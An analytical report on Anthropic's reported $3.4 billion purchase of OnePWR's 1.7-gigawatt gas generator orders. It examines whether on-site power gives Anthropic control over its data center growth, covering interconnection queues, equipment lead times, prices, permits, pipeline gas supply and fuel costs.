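# Anthropic's $3.4 billion gas generator purchase, power autonomy and its stock market listing

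## What Anthropic bought, and what Fortune said about it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, agreed in late September 2026 to take over orders for gas-fired generators with a combined capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, for a reported $3.4 billion. The seller, OnePWR Solutions, a power developer in San Antonio, Texas, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar. The Financial Times revealed Anthropic's part in the deal on 8 November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune on 10 November, presented the purchase as a way to secure "power autonomy" before that sale. Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR had confirmed the deal by then, and most of its details come from one unnamed person.

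### Electricity for a data center

The largest data centers now use so much electricity that the industry measures their size in gigawatts. A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. It measures the rate of electricity use, so a one-gigawatt site draws a billion watts the whole time it runs at full capacity.

The 1.7 gigawatts in Anthropic's deal is nameplate capacity, the most the generators can produce when all of them run at full output. The computers will get less, because cooling uses some of the power, cables and transformers lose a little more, and a site that relies on its own generators has to keep several in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. Engineers call the power that reaches the computers IT capacity. News reports often confuse the two figures, and the gap between them can be large.

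Most big users of electricity draw it from the public grid through a physical link called an interconnection, which the utility has to approve. The utility first studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and it often has to build new ones before it can connect the customer. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that building new power plants can easily take more than five years and that connecting a data center also takes years. One of its analysts, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, discussed on a Latitude Media podcast how the queue for grid connections is forcing OpenAI and Anthropic to supply their own power.

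Bringing your own power means on-site generation, or making electricity at or beside the data center that uses it. The plant usually sits behind the meter, on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so its power never passes through the public grid. A recent example is the Monarch Compute Campus near Point Pleasant, West Virginia, for which Caterpillar is to supply 2 gigawatts of equipment. According to Modern Power Systems, the plant is designed to supply the campus without new utility lines, with batteries to absorb the extreme swings in demand from AI computing.

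A behind-the-meter site may still have a grid connection, which it can use as a backup or for part of its supply. An off-grid site has no working connection, so its computers stop if its generators or fuel supply fail. Some operators start with their own generators and switch to the grid once they are connected. Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has said which arrangement these generators are for.

### How the deal came about

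OnePWR normally sells electricity rather than generating equipment. It builds, owns and runs a plant on or next to a customer's site, and the customer signs a long-term contract for the output (a power purchase agreement). In February 2026, OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced that it had more than 400 megawatts (0.4 gigawatts) of generating equipment in stock and expected to receive more than 800 megawatts over the following 24 months. The next month, Caterpillar (2026) announced a collaboration with OnePWR and Vero3, a carbon storage company, to design gas plants for data centers that would capture their carbon dioxide and bury it. The partners planned to start with a 500-megawatt site, which OnePWR would own and operate.

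OnePWR was short of money, according to the Financial Times report that Stan (2026) relayed in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* for the technology site The Next Web. Neither announcement hinted at this. OnePWR had ordered the generators about two years earlier, which would be around the autumn of 2024, and needed funds to complete the purchase. A Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), adds that OnePWR placed the order before a recent rise in prices.

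OnePWR held a place in Caterpillar's production queue, probably at an old price, but could not pay for it. Anthropic had the money but no place in the queue, so it took over the existing orders and avoided waiting for Caterpillar to schedule another large one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* focuses on this point.

Anthropic first planned to buy power from OnePWR, but later took over the generator orders and the work of installing the machines. Under a typical power purchase agreement, OnePWR would have paid for the plant and kept it running, and Anthropic would have paid for the electricity it received. Anthropic now carries the risk of having to pay for the generators without a finished data center to put them beside, but it can decide where they go.

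Stan reported that Anthropic did not buy OnePWR itself and that none of OnePWR's employees moved to Anthropic. That is slightly at odds with Hong's statement that the arrangement includes the engineering and construction capabilities needed to install the equipment, since those capabilities depend mostly on people. The most likely explanation is a service contract. ServerNews wrote that OnePWR will help install the generators at Anthropic's data centers, including the engineering and construction work.

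The generators should become available over the next two years, so the last of them may not arrive until the second half of 2028. Anthropic is paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts, or about $2,000 per kilowatt of nameplate capacity. Nobody has published a breakdown of the total. Part must go to Caterpillar and part to installation, and some may be a premium to OnePWR for its place in the queue.

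### What is documented, and what rests on one source

The first public sign of the deal was a short notice from Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR. It announced the $3.4 billion sale of OnePWR's power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Hong dates the notice to late September. Its web address ends in 20260901, which could mean 1 September or could just be how the bank files notices by month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) pointed out that Piper Sandler did not name Anthropic or state the platform's capacity.

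All other details of the deal came out on Sunday 8 November, when the Financial Times identified the buyer. The newspaper cited one person with knowledge of the transaction. Anthropic and OnePWR declined to comment to the Financial Times and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or, two days later, to Fortune. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). Several outlets then repeated the story, but their coverage doesn't make it more reliable because it all relies on the same account.

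The price and the seller depend very little on the single source, because Piper Sandler published both. Anthropic's identity as the buyer depends on that source somewhat more, but it is very likely correct, since only a handful of companies fit the description "frontier AI lab" and can spend $3.4 billion on generators. The capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, the two-year-old order, OnePWR's lack of money and Anthropic's first plan to buy power all come from the source alone. Caterpillar's role has some outside support, since the March announcement shows that the two companies were already working together.

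Of the reported details, the capacity fits least well with what OnePWR had published. Its February figures add up to a little over 1.2 gigawatts, about half a gigawatt less than the 1.7 it reportedly sold in September. Both could be right, because OnePWR gave its figures as minimums and counted only deliveries due within 24 months, and it may have ordered more in the spring. Still, no published document contains the 1.7 figure, so any calculation that starts from it has the same weakness.

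EconoTimes found no mention of OnePWR in Anthropic's S-1/A of 2 November. An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, before it sells shares to the public, and an S-1/A is an amended version. It sets out the company's finances, commitments and risks. Investors can sue over material misstatements in it, which makes it better evidence than most of what a company publishes about itself. Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in aggregate commitments in the filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and EconoTimes found no indication of whether the generators are part of that total. They would make up less than 0.4 percent of it, and a company does not have to name every supplier, so the omission is weak evidence against the deal.

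Anthropic did disclose in the same filing that some of its planned data centers will generate power from gas on site, and that the fuel costs will be passed on to it. EconoTimes noted that nothing in the filing links those terms to OnePWR. The wording suggests a different arrangement, in which someone else buys the gas, such as a developer who runs the plant and bills Anthropic. The public record doesn't show whether the filing concerns other sites or Anthropic plans to hand its new generators to such a developer.

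Neither company has said where the generators will go, or whether they will go to one site or several, which is the largest gap in what they have disclosed. Without a location, outsiders cannot check whether a gas pipeline with spare capacity runs nearby, what local air pollution rules allow, or how long a grid connection there would have taken. The companies also have not said who will operate the generators or who will supply the gas.

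The Financial Times also called the deal the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI company, and Fortune put a version of this in its headline. The record applies only to AI companies, since the Monarch order is bigger, at 2 gigawatts. Power companies and data center builders normally take on equipment at this scale, and it is new for an AI developer to do so itself.

### Piston engines or turbines

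Reports differ on what kind of machine Anthropic bought. Tom's Hardware used "gas turbine" in its headline and "gas-fired generators" in its text. A German report, *Strom für die KI* (2026), used *Erdgasturbinen* (natural gas turbines) in its headline. Fortune and The Next Web referred only to generators.

Piston engines and turbines both burn natural gas to turn a shaft that drives an electrical generator. A piston engine (or reciprocating engine) burns the gas in cylinders, where the expanding gas pushes pistons, as in a truck engine. A turbine, like a jet engine, compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot stream through rows of blades to spin them. Piston engines tend to be smaller, so a large plant needs many of them but loses little output when one stops. A large turbine produces far more power, so the operator needs a larger reserve in case one fails.

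Piston engines used to be a minor option for data centers. SemiAnalysis now counts the dozens of companies that supply them among the biggest winners from the rush to on-site power, with units from 0.5 to 20 megawatts going into service in large numbers. Caterpillar's *Fast, Flexible Power* describes a plant in St. George, Utah, where six of the company's gas engine sets produce 15 megawatts, or 2.5 megawatts each. Producing 1.7 gigawatts would take 680 sets of that size.

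The generators seem more likely to be piston engines than turbines, though a model number or an air permit application could show otherwise. Caterpillar sells both, but in its March announcement it listed "natural gas and diesel generation equipment" separately from gas turbines, so it normally uses "gas generator" to mean an engine. Fortune and other outlets got the phrase "heavy-duty" gas generators from the Financial Times, and none of the outlets that wrote "turbine" gave a source for it. The type of generator affects how many machines Anthropic has to install and how many it must keep idle as a reserve, but not which fuel they burn.

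### What Fortune claimed

Fortune wrote in its headline that Anthropic made the deal "to secure AI autonomy ahead of planned IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). In the article's summary, it wrote that Anthropic "secured power autonomy" ahead of an IPO that would value the company at an estimated $1.3 trillion. Anthropic is not known to have used either phrase about the purchase.

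Power autonomy has a fairly definite meaning, which is that a company controls its own electricity supply. AI autonomy is broader and could cover chips, buildings, cloud contracts or nearly anything else an AI company needs from others. Hong's article moves between the two. The section headed "Looking for more autonomy" first discusses the many companies Anthropic relies on for computing, among them Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It then describes what Anthropic's S-1 calls "Anthropic Direct", an arrangement in which Anthropic leases chips itself and has them placed in data centers dedicated to its use. Buildings take longer to prepare than chips and cost much less, so Anthropic can commit to the buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs.

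That is independence, but mainly from cloud companies. The generators contribute to it only if they power Anthropic Direct sites. That would be a sensible use for them, but nobody has confirmed it.

The article is also more careful than its headline. Hong reports Anthropic's warnings to investors that gas prices are volatile and that data center operators will compete for the same gas and pipelines. The headline describes Anthropic as buying "gas-powered data centers", but the company took over a set of equipment orders. The word "secured" is premature, because Caterpillar has up to two years to deliver the machines.

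The narrower phrase is the one worth testing. It combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first is that Anthropic controls its supply, meaning it can decide when and where electricity reaches its computers without waiting on a utility. That claim fails to the extent that another company, such as a pipeline operator or Caterpillar itself, can still hold up the power.

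Fortune also implied that computing would grow faster, which mostly means that data centers would open sooner. In an article on why AI companies generate their own power, SemiAnalysis estimated that an AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early is worth billions. At that rate, the extra six months would bring in $2 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue, before costs. Owning generators brings in that much only where a lack of electricity is delaying the site. If the chips or the building are late, the generators stand idle. The generators' 1.7 gigawatts is also less than half of the computing capacity expected by ServerNews, which forecasts more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and growth of as much again in 2027.

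The claim about investors is the least explicit of the three. It depends on the words "ahead of", which can mean that Anthropic bought the generators to strengthen its case for the share sale or only that the purchase came first. Anthropic's conduct would be odd if it wanted the purchase to impress investors, because it announced nothing, did not name OnePWR in the filing of 2 November, and declined to comment to the Financial Times. Hong reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.3 trillion at the time and offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

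## The case that owning generators gives Anthropic control over its growth

A company with its own generators does not have to wait for a utility to connect its data center. SemiAnalysis argues that electricity costs so little, compared with what AI computers earn, that a developer should pay well above the normal price to get it sooner. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) set out this argument last December, and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) updated it a few weeks before Anthropic's deal. SemiAnalysis sells data on these projects to suppliers and investors, so it has an interest in the trade looking important. However, it counts only firm orders, project by project, not announcements.

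### Why a grid connection takes years

A developer begins by applying to the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Holbrook and colleagues describe modest fees and deposits that let developers secure a large site for a few million dollars and sell it on at a quick profit. Many developers therefore applied to several utilities at once. By the middle of 2024, the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, and the developers behind 68 percent of them did not yet control the land. Pandey and colleagues put total requests across the United States at roughly 1,000 gigawatts.

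The utility then studies how each request for a large new load would affect the lines, substations and power plants around it, because supply and demand on a grid have to match almost exactly at every moment. In some places the network changes so quickly that a study is out of date before engineers finish it. Federal regulators have pushed grid operators to study requests in batches, but those reforms only took hold in 2025.

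If the study finds too little capacity, someone has to pay for upgrades. Anthropic acknowledged in its statement on *covering electricity price increases* that connecting data centers often requires costly new transmission lines or substations. A gigawatt site may also need new power plants because, according to Holbrook and colleagues, US grids have almost no firm capacity left at that scale. The site would then have to wait about five years for a new plant.

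Construction comes last, and the developer has little control over the schedule. Utility agreements usually have weaker penalties for late delivery than contracts for on-site power.

How long a data center waits for grid power depends heavily on its location. The large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power about two years earlier, in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. In Texas, developers were submitting tens of gigawatts of requests every month by late 2025, while approvals over the previous twelve months totaled barely more than one gigawatt. Many of those requests were speculative, so a serious applicant's chances are better than the ratio suggests, but it still has to wait while the utility works through the others. Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1 that grid connections, transmission projects and new power sources can all take years, EconoTimes reported.

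### The queue for generators

Many companies have decided to generate their own power instead of relying on the grid, so there is now a queue for generators too. By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter power at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts gas capacity dedicated to data centers at 177 gigawatts, but that figure includes everything developers have planned.

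Turbines are the hardest to get. Manufacturers are sold out until after 2030, partly because utilities want the same machines. The blades are also a bottleneck. They must survive extreme heat, so manufacturers make them from single-crystal nickel alloys, using ceramic cores that are in short supply.

Piston engines run cooler and are made mostly of cast iron, steel and aluminum, and utilities buy fewer of them. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the wait for them at 15 to 24 months and noted that waits were growing for every type of generator.

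The "six-year waitlist" in Tom's Hardware's headline seems too long for Anthropic's purchase, because six years is closer to the wait for a large turbine and Anthropic probably bought piston engines. At last December's lead times, new engines ordered in September 2026 would have arrived between the end of 2027 and the autumn of 2028. Anthropic's generators should become available over two years, so the last of them may arrive little sooner than new ones would have.

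The advantage is larger if the first machines arrive early in that period, or if the wait for engines has lengthened during 2026. The size of the order also matters, because Caterpillar could hardly fit in 1.7 gigawatts at short notice. INNIO, which makes the widely used Jenbacher engines, could build 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025, so the order would take up about half a year's output for a manufacturer that size.

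A place in the queue will probably lose value over time. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to reach about 10 gigawatts a year by 2030. If demand growth slows, companies that order later will wait less.

The plant also needs other scarce equipment, including transformers to change the voltage and switchgear, the heavy-duty switches and breakers that route the power and cut it off when something goes wrong. Hong reported that Anthropic warned investors that such equipment can take years to obtain and that manufacturers face tariffs, higher prices and limited capacity. Holbrook and colleagues think the shortage is moving from generators to these parts, which data centers also need for their own electrical systems. Nobody has said whether Anthropic's $3.4 billion covers them.

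### What the price bought

The $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic is paying includes engineering and construction, so the closest comparison is with the prices Pandey and colleagues gave in December 2025, which also include installation.

| Equipment | Price per kilowatt, installed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's generators (September 2026) | $2,000 | up to about 24 months |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
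| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |

Anthropic paid the top of the range for piston engines. At the bottom, the same capacity would have cost about $2.9 billion. Prices were rising when Pandey and colleagues wrote, so by September $2,000 may have been an ordinary price, or even a slightly good one, but it doesn't look like a bargain.

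That is a little surprising, since OnePWR reportedly ordered before prices rose. OnePWR probably kept some of the difference. Delivery slots for turbines now trade on a secondary market, and in the clearest public case the buyer paid 16 percent more than the original fixed price, or 46 percent more once all costs were counted. If OnePWR charged a 16 percent premium on the whole package, its own price was about $1,720 per kilowatt. OnePWR's need for money weakened its bargaining position, but an investment bank was advising it on the sale. Anthropic may have gained much more from the earlier place in the queue than from the older price.

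A complete plant costs more than this. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data center typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Such a plant needs far more than a gigawatt of generators for each gigawatt of IT capacity. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for example, uses over five hundred 4.25-megawatt engines to supply 1.4 gigawatts of computing, or about 1.5 gigawatts of engines per gigawatt of IT capacity. At that ratio, $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity is roughly $3,300 per kilowatt of nameplate capacity.

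The gap between $3,300 and $2,000 probably reflects the batteries, electrical equipment and other parts of a finished plant that Anthropic's price may leave out. If so, Anthropic or its partners could have to spend about $2.2 billion more before all the generators can run a data center.

### Anthropic Direct and what to secure first

The purchase makes more sense as part of Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to lease its own chips and dedicated data centers. A cloud company supplies the building, the electricity and the chips in one contract, but under Anthropic Direct they are separate commitments.

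22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts the rent for a building with power at about $2 million per megawatt a year, while recent deals for rented computing with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips cost about $16 million per megawatt. For a 100-megawatt site, Anthropic could therefore hold the building and its power for about $200 million a year and put off deciding on most of the remaining $1.4 billion a year.

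Chips and power also take different amounts of time to arrange. Anthropic normally arranges its computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). For a site due to open in July 2028, it would have to commit to the chips in the first half of 2027. At last year's lead times, it would have to order piston engines between July 2026 and April 2027. It would have to apply for a grid connection by the summer of 2026 at the latest. Anthropic therefore has to commit to power before it can know how many chips it will want or which kind will be best.

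Securing power early also protects Anthropic if it underestimates how much computing capacity it will need. It wrote in the S-1 that it has done so in the past, and that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its capacity. If this happens again, Anthropic can still order chips a year ahead as long as it has a building with power; otherwise it must first arrange power with the utility.

Anthropic Direct usually leaves power to other companies. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic's partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic pays them rent. The $3.4 billion generator deal is about seven times the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so the company must have had a reason to take on power itself.

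One good reason is that Anthropic can in principle move generators to another site if a landlord's project falls behind, which it couldn't do with a grid connection. It can also consider sites that have land and gas but no grid connection, which gives it more landlords to choose from. This wider choice helps because Anthropic is trying to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it computers but also compete with it, and which could put their own needs first when computers are short. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks to lease up to a gigawatt directly from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo.

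After a site gets its grid connection, Anthropic can keep the generators there as backup or move them to the next site, so it has not necessarily tied $3.4 billion to one location for the life of the machines. Moving hundreds of engines would take time and money, though, and each new site would need its own permit and gas supply.

### What a month is worth

This spending is worthwhile only if opening data centers sooner brings in enough money. The most quoted figure is $1.3 billion of extra revenue for each month gained, from The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. Parekh (2026) relayed the calculation in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's data centers. The illustration at the top of the post shows Anthropic's total capacity growing to more than 15 gigawatts, followed by the words "Every month early: +$1.3 billion", so a reader could easily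 take the figure as the gain for the whole company.

Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company that now develops data centers, is building a campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana. The campus will draw 330 megawatts, of which 245 megawatts will reach the computers. Based on investors' and analysts' estimates, Anthropic might earn $1.3 billion a month from this one campus if it used all 245 megawatts for inference (running finished models for customers) and none for training new models.

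The campus will also get its power from the grid, with the utility Entergy Louisiana supplying the 330 megawatts, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*. The $1.3 billion is therefore an estimate of what opening early is worth, whatever the power source, and isn't evidence that gas generators would have made this site open sooner.

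The Information's figure scales up to about $64 billion a year per gigawatt of IT capacity. Holbrook and colleagues write that inference can bring in $100 billion. Both are far above the $10 billion to $12 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated last December, mainly because SemiAnalysis was estimating what a cloud company earns by renting out computers. Anthropic sells the output of its models, which is worth much more than the rent.

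Anthropic's results suggest that the newer figures are high for an average site. Parekh reports that leasing the chips for the Louisiana campus might cost about $200 million a month, so the estimate works out to $6.50 of revenue for each dollar of chip rent. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which is about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar spent. Much of the difference must come from training, which earns nothing directly and which Anthropic expected to cost more than twice as much as inference this year. At the company-wide ratio, the Louisiana campus would bring in about $410 million a month.

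Suppose a campus of this size has its chips and building ready, and on-site generators let it open six months before the utility could connect it. A complete power plant would cost about $1.2 billion, based on Holbrook and colleagues' figure of $5 billion per gigawatt.

| For 245 megawatts of IT capacity | All inference, The Information's estimate | Anthropic's company-wide ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per month | $1.3 billion | $0.41 billion |
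| Chip lease per month | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Left after six months | $6.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Cost of the whole power plant | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The plant pays for itself in a little over a month on The Information's estimate, and in almost the full six months on the more cautious one. Anthropic would still have a working plant afterwards. Neither calculation includes staff, fuel or the building's rent.

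Paying more for the electricity itself would hardly change the result. At the typical wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, running the campus at its full 330 megawatts costs about $12 million a month. If power from the generators cost twice as much, Anthropic would pay another $12 million a month, less than 1 percent of the higher revenue estimate and about 3 percent of the lower one.

Holbrook and colleagues argue, more dramatically, that a company like Anthropic can pay back a power plant with 20 days of inference revenue. The arithmetic is right, since $5 billion is about 18 days of revenue at $100 billion a year, but the comparison attributes all of the site's revenue to the plant. The chips and the building are just as necessary and cost far more. Parekh puts the total investment at over $50 billion per gigawatt, so the power plant accounts for at most a tenth. The better argument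 is that a company shouldn't leave the chips and building idle to save money on the power plant.

### Generators without a site, a permit or gas

A company can have its generators delivered and still lack electricity. Holbrook and colleagues, who favor on-site power, write that a turbine order and a nearby pipeline "do not make a project". A developer still needs financing, an air permit, a firm gas supply, the rest of the electrical equipment and enough skilled workers, and must then get the plant to run steadily without a grid. Some companies have ordered turbines with no site to put them on, and failed projects are one reason a secondary market exists.

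The permit a plant needs depends on how much it could emit if it ran at full output all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides faces a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. At a well-controlled emission rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plant reaches that limit at about 259 megawatts. Putting all 1.7 gigawatts at one site would produce around 1,640 tons. Spreading the generators over several sites could keep each plant under the limit, though in Dallas and Houston, which fail the federal ozone standard, the limit is only 25 tons. Even in Texas, where permitting is relatively fast, a permit can take a year or more.

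Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is developing in New Mexico, shows that generating equipment is of little help without permits and a gas supply. The developer applied for permits for two gas plants, each sized to stay just below the 250-ton limit. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew both applications in April 2026 and redesigned the project around fuel cells. The pipeline meant to supply the campus still had no approved route when it missed its contractual date in August, so turbines at the site would have had no gas to burn.

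The time Anthropic saves therefore depends on the slowest of the other steps. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline to new utility power plants will take 19 months from the federal application to the first gas. Suppose one of Anthropic's sites needs a similar pipeline, and Anthropic applies for it on the day it takes over the generator orders. If new engines would take 24 months to arrive and the engines from OnePWR's order take 12, the site can open after 19 months instead of 24, and OnePWR's engines spend seven months in storage.

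This objection is strongest against a company that buys generators before looking for somewhere to put them. Anthropic can work on permits and pipelines while Caterpillar builds the machines. It can also avoid the problem that stopped OnePWR. Developers of on-site power often get stuck because lenders want a committed customer, customers want a believable schedule, and the developer can't offer a schedule until it has paid deposits on the equipment. Anthropic is the customer and has the money to pay the deposits, so it can skip that negotiation.

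Anthropic also has places where the generators might go. Holbrook and colleagues report that its largest Texas campus, for which Google provides a financial backstop, will use more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. Anthropic has separately signed for 300 to 500 megawatts from Enchanted Rock, a supplier of small gas engines. The Texas figure is close to the 1.7 gigawatts in the OnePWR deal, but nobody has linked the deal to the campus, which may already have had its equipment on order. If the generators are for that campus, or for another whose permits and gas are well advanced, the purchase probably saves Anthropic several months. If they have no site yet, Anthropic has a place in the queue for generators but still has to join the queues for permits and gas.

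## The case that the generators replace one dependence with another

Anthropic can avoid waiting for a utility by generating its own electricity, but it then needs a steady supply of gas, a pipeline to deliver it, permits to burn it and people who can keep the engines running. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's own warnings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has a risk section titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) drew the gas industry's attention to it and concluded that Anthropic worries more about pipeline capacity than about the gas itself. That conclusion suits a trade publication for drillers and pipeline companies, but a passage Hong quoted in Fortune supports it. Anthropic expects competition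 for gas and pipelines to grow in particular areas, because regulations make on-site power feasible only in some jurisdictions. Pipelines may therefore fill up first where gas plants are easiest to build.

Anthropic will bear the fuel costs at some planned sites, and Global Data Center Hub found no cap on them in the filing. Some of Anthropic's arrangements for dedicated power and data centers run for an initial 20 years, with charges that rise every year. Its leases for Broadcom equipment last five years, so it could still be paying for a power plant after replacing the chips several times. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's contract to buy power.

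These terms may not cover the generators from OnePWR. If Anthropic owns and runs them itself, it avoids a developer's 20-year charge for the plant but still has to buy the gas.

The rest of the section is more general. Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) quotes warnings about labor shortages, permitting delays, tariffs and scrutiny from local communities. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks they are. The contract terms are stronger evidence because Anthropic has already agreed to them.

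Switching to another fuel would be difficult. Anthropic told investors that clean energy might cost more or not be available on time in the amounts it needs, according to Latitude Media's late-October newsletter issue *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*.

### What the fuel would cost

Natural gas in the United States is usually priced per million British thermal units (MMBtu), a measure of the heat the gas contains. The heat an engine needs to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity depends on the model, which neither Anthropic nor Caterpillar has named. Holbrook and colleagues report that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 megawatts of similar piston engines at a campus called Nexus Hubbard. At the normal heat content of pipeline gas, that is roughly 8,300 to 8,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

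Suppose Anthropic's generators use 8,500 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour and average 80 percent of their combined capacity over the year, which allows for engines in reserve or under repair. They would then produce about 11.9 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year and burn about 101 million MMBtu of gas. Each $1 rise in the price per MMBtu would add about $100 million a year to the fuel bill.

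| Gas price per MMBtu (illustrative) | Fuel cost per year | Fuel cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $304 million | $25.50 |
| $5 | $506 million | $42.50 |
| $8 | $810 million | $68.00 |

If gas cost about $5.90 per MMBtu, the fuel alone would cost as much as electricity at the typical wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Anthropic would also have to pay for the plant and its upkeep.

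Gas prices can move quickly. In late October, Marcellus Drilling News reported that prices for immediate delivery in the Northeast and Appalachia had jumped by up to 58 percent, despite warm weather. Latitude Media expects data centers to push prices up further, at a time when the war with Iran and the bottlenecks in the Strait of Hormuz have already raised demand for American gas exports. Holbrook and colleagues are less worried about supply, because high oil prices encourage drilling and oil wells also produce gas that their owners have to sell.

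Even a large rise in gas prices would be small next to the revenue from the computers. If Anthropic keeps as much spare capacity as OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas, 1.7 gigawatts of generators could support about 1.1 gigawatts of IT capacity. At Anthropic's company-wide ratio of revenue to computing costs, that much computing would bring in roughly $22 billion a year. A rise from $3 to $8 per MMBtu would add $500 million to the annual gas bill, a little over 2 percent of that revenue, so Anthropic would be unlikely to shut down the computers to avoid paying it.

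### Getting the gas to the generators

Delivery is a more serious problem. A power plant can buy firm or interruptible pipeline service. Under a firm contract, the pipeline company reserves space for up to a set amount of gas each day between specified points. It can cut off interruptible customers when the pipeline is full, which is most likely in cold weather, when homes need gas for heating. A data center that runs around the clock needs firm service or another source of power for when its gas is cut off.

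Anthropic's generators would need about 340 million cubic feet of gas a day at full output, based on scaling up from Nexus Hubbard. The 13-mile pipeline that will supply new utility plants in Louisiana can carry a billion cubic feet a day, about three times as much. Anthropic would have to reserve enough pipeline capacity for its busiest day, although it would use only about 270 million cubic feet on an average day.

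Many other developers want the same pipeline space. The research firm Cleanview counted 110 gigawatts of on-site gas projects in October, up from 20 gigawatts in the summer of 2025, Latitude Media reported. If developers built all 177 gigawatts in Better Data Center Project's count, they would need about 35 pipelines the size of the one in Louisiana. They won't build all of it, but Better Data Center Project also counts another 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the public grid, and many of those will burn gas too.

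Nexus Hubbard's developer has applied for an air permit for 5,230 megawatts of generation, but its contracted gas could run only about a seventh of that. Holbrook and colleagues think the developer may have more gas contracts coming, or may have applied before looking for the gas.

One pipeline often isn't enough, because a single fault could stop the whole plant. A developer can add a second pipeline, store liquefied gas on site or buy engines that also run on another fuel. The plant may also need spare compressors to maintain gas pressure. Engines can lose output if the gas's composition changes too much.

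Some of this is easier in Texas, where a developer can build its own pipeline with approval from one state agency, the Railroad Commission, plus federal permits for water crossings. One developer has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, less than 4 percent of what Anthropic paid for the generators. But even a developer with enough money may have to detour around a landowner who refuses, because it cannot force a purely private pipeline across their land.

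If the pipeline is late, a company can truck in compressed gas. VoltaGrid, which supplies power to data centers under long-term contracts, offers this as a temporary service.

### Why AI computers damage generators

Training an AI model makes a data center's power demand unusually unsteady. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so demand can change by several megawatts within milliseconds. On a large grid, the heavy rotating parts of many generators absorb these changes, and one data center makes little difference. An off-grid plant has only its own machines to absorb them.

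At the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The jolts twisted the shafts between the turbines and their generators back and forth, which wears the shafts out early. Sudden drops in demand can also increase pollution, because many modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their full output.

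Latitude Media gathered several reports of equipment trouble from 2026:

- In Loudoun County, Virginia, the on-site turbine plant at Vantage's VA2 data center had a "critical power failure" in the summer. The site ran on backup diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, and residents complained about noise and air pollution, the television station WUSA9 reported.
- In Memphis, turbines at xAI's Colossus campus cracked, according to Bloomberg. xAI installed Tesla batteries to absorb the power swings.
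- Turbines also cracked at smaller projects in the United Kingdom, Bloomberg reported.
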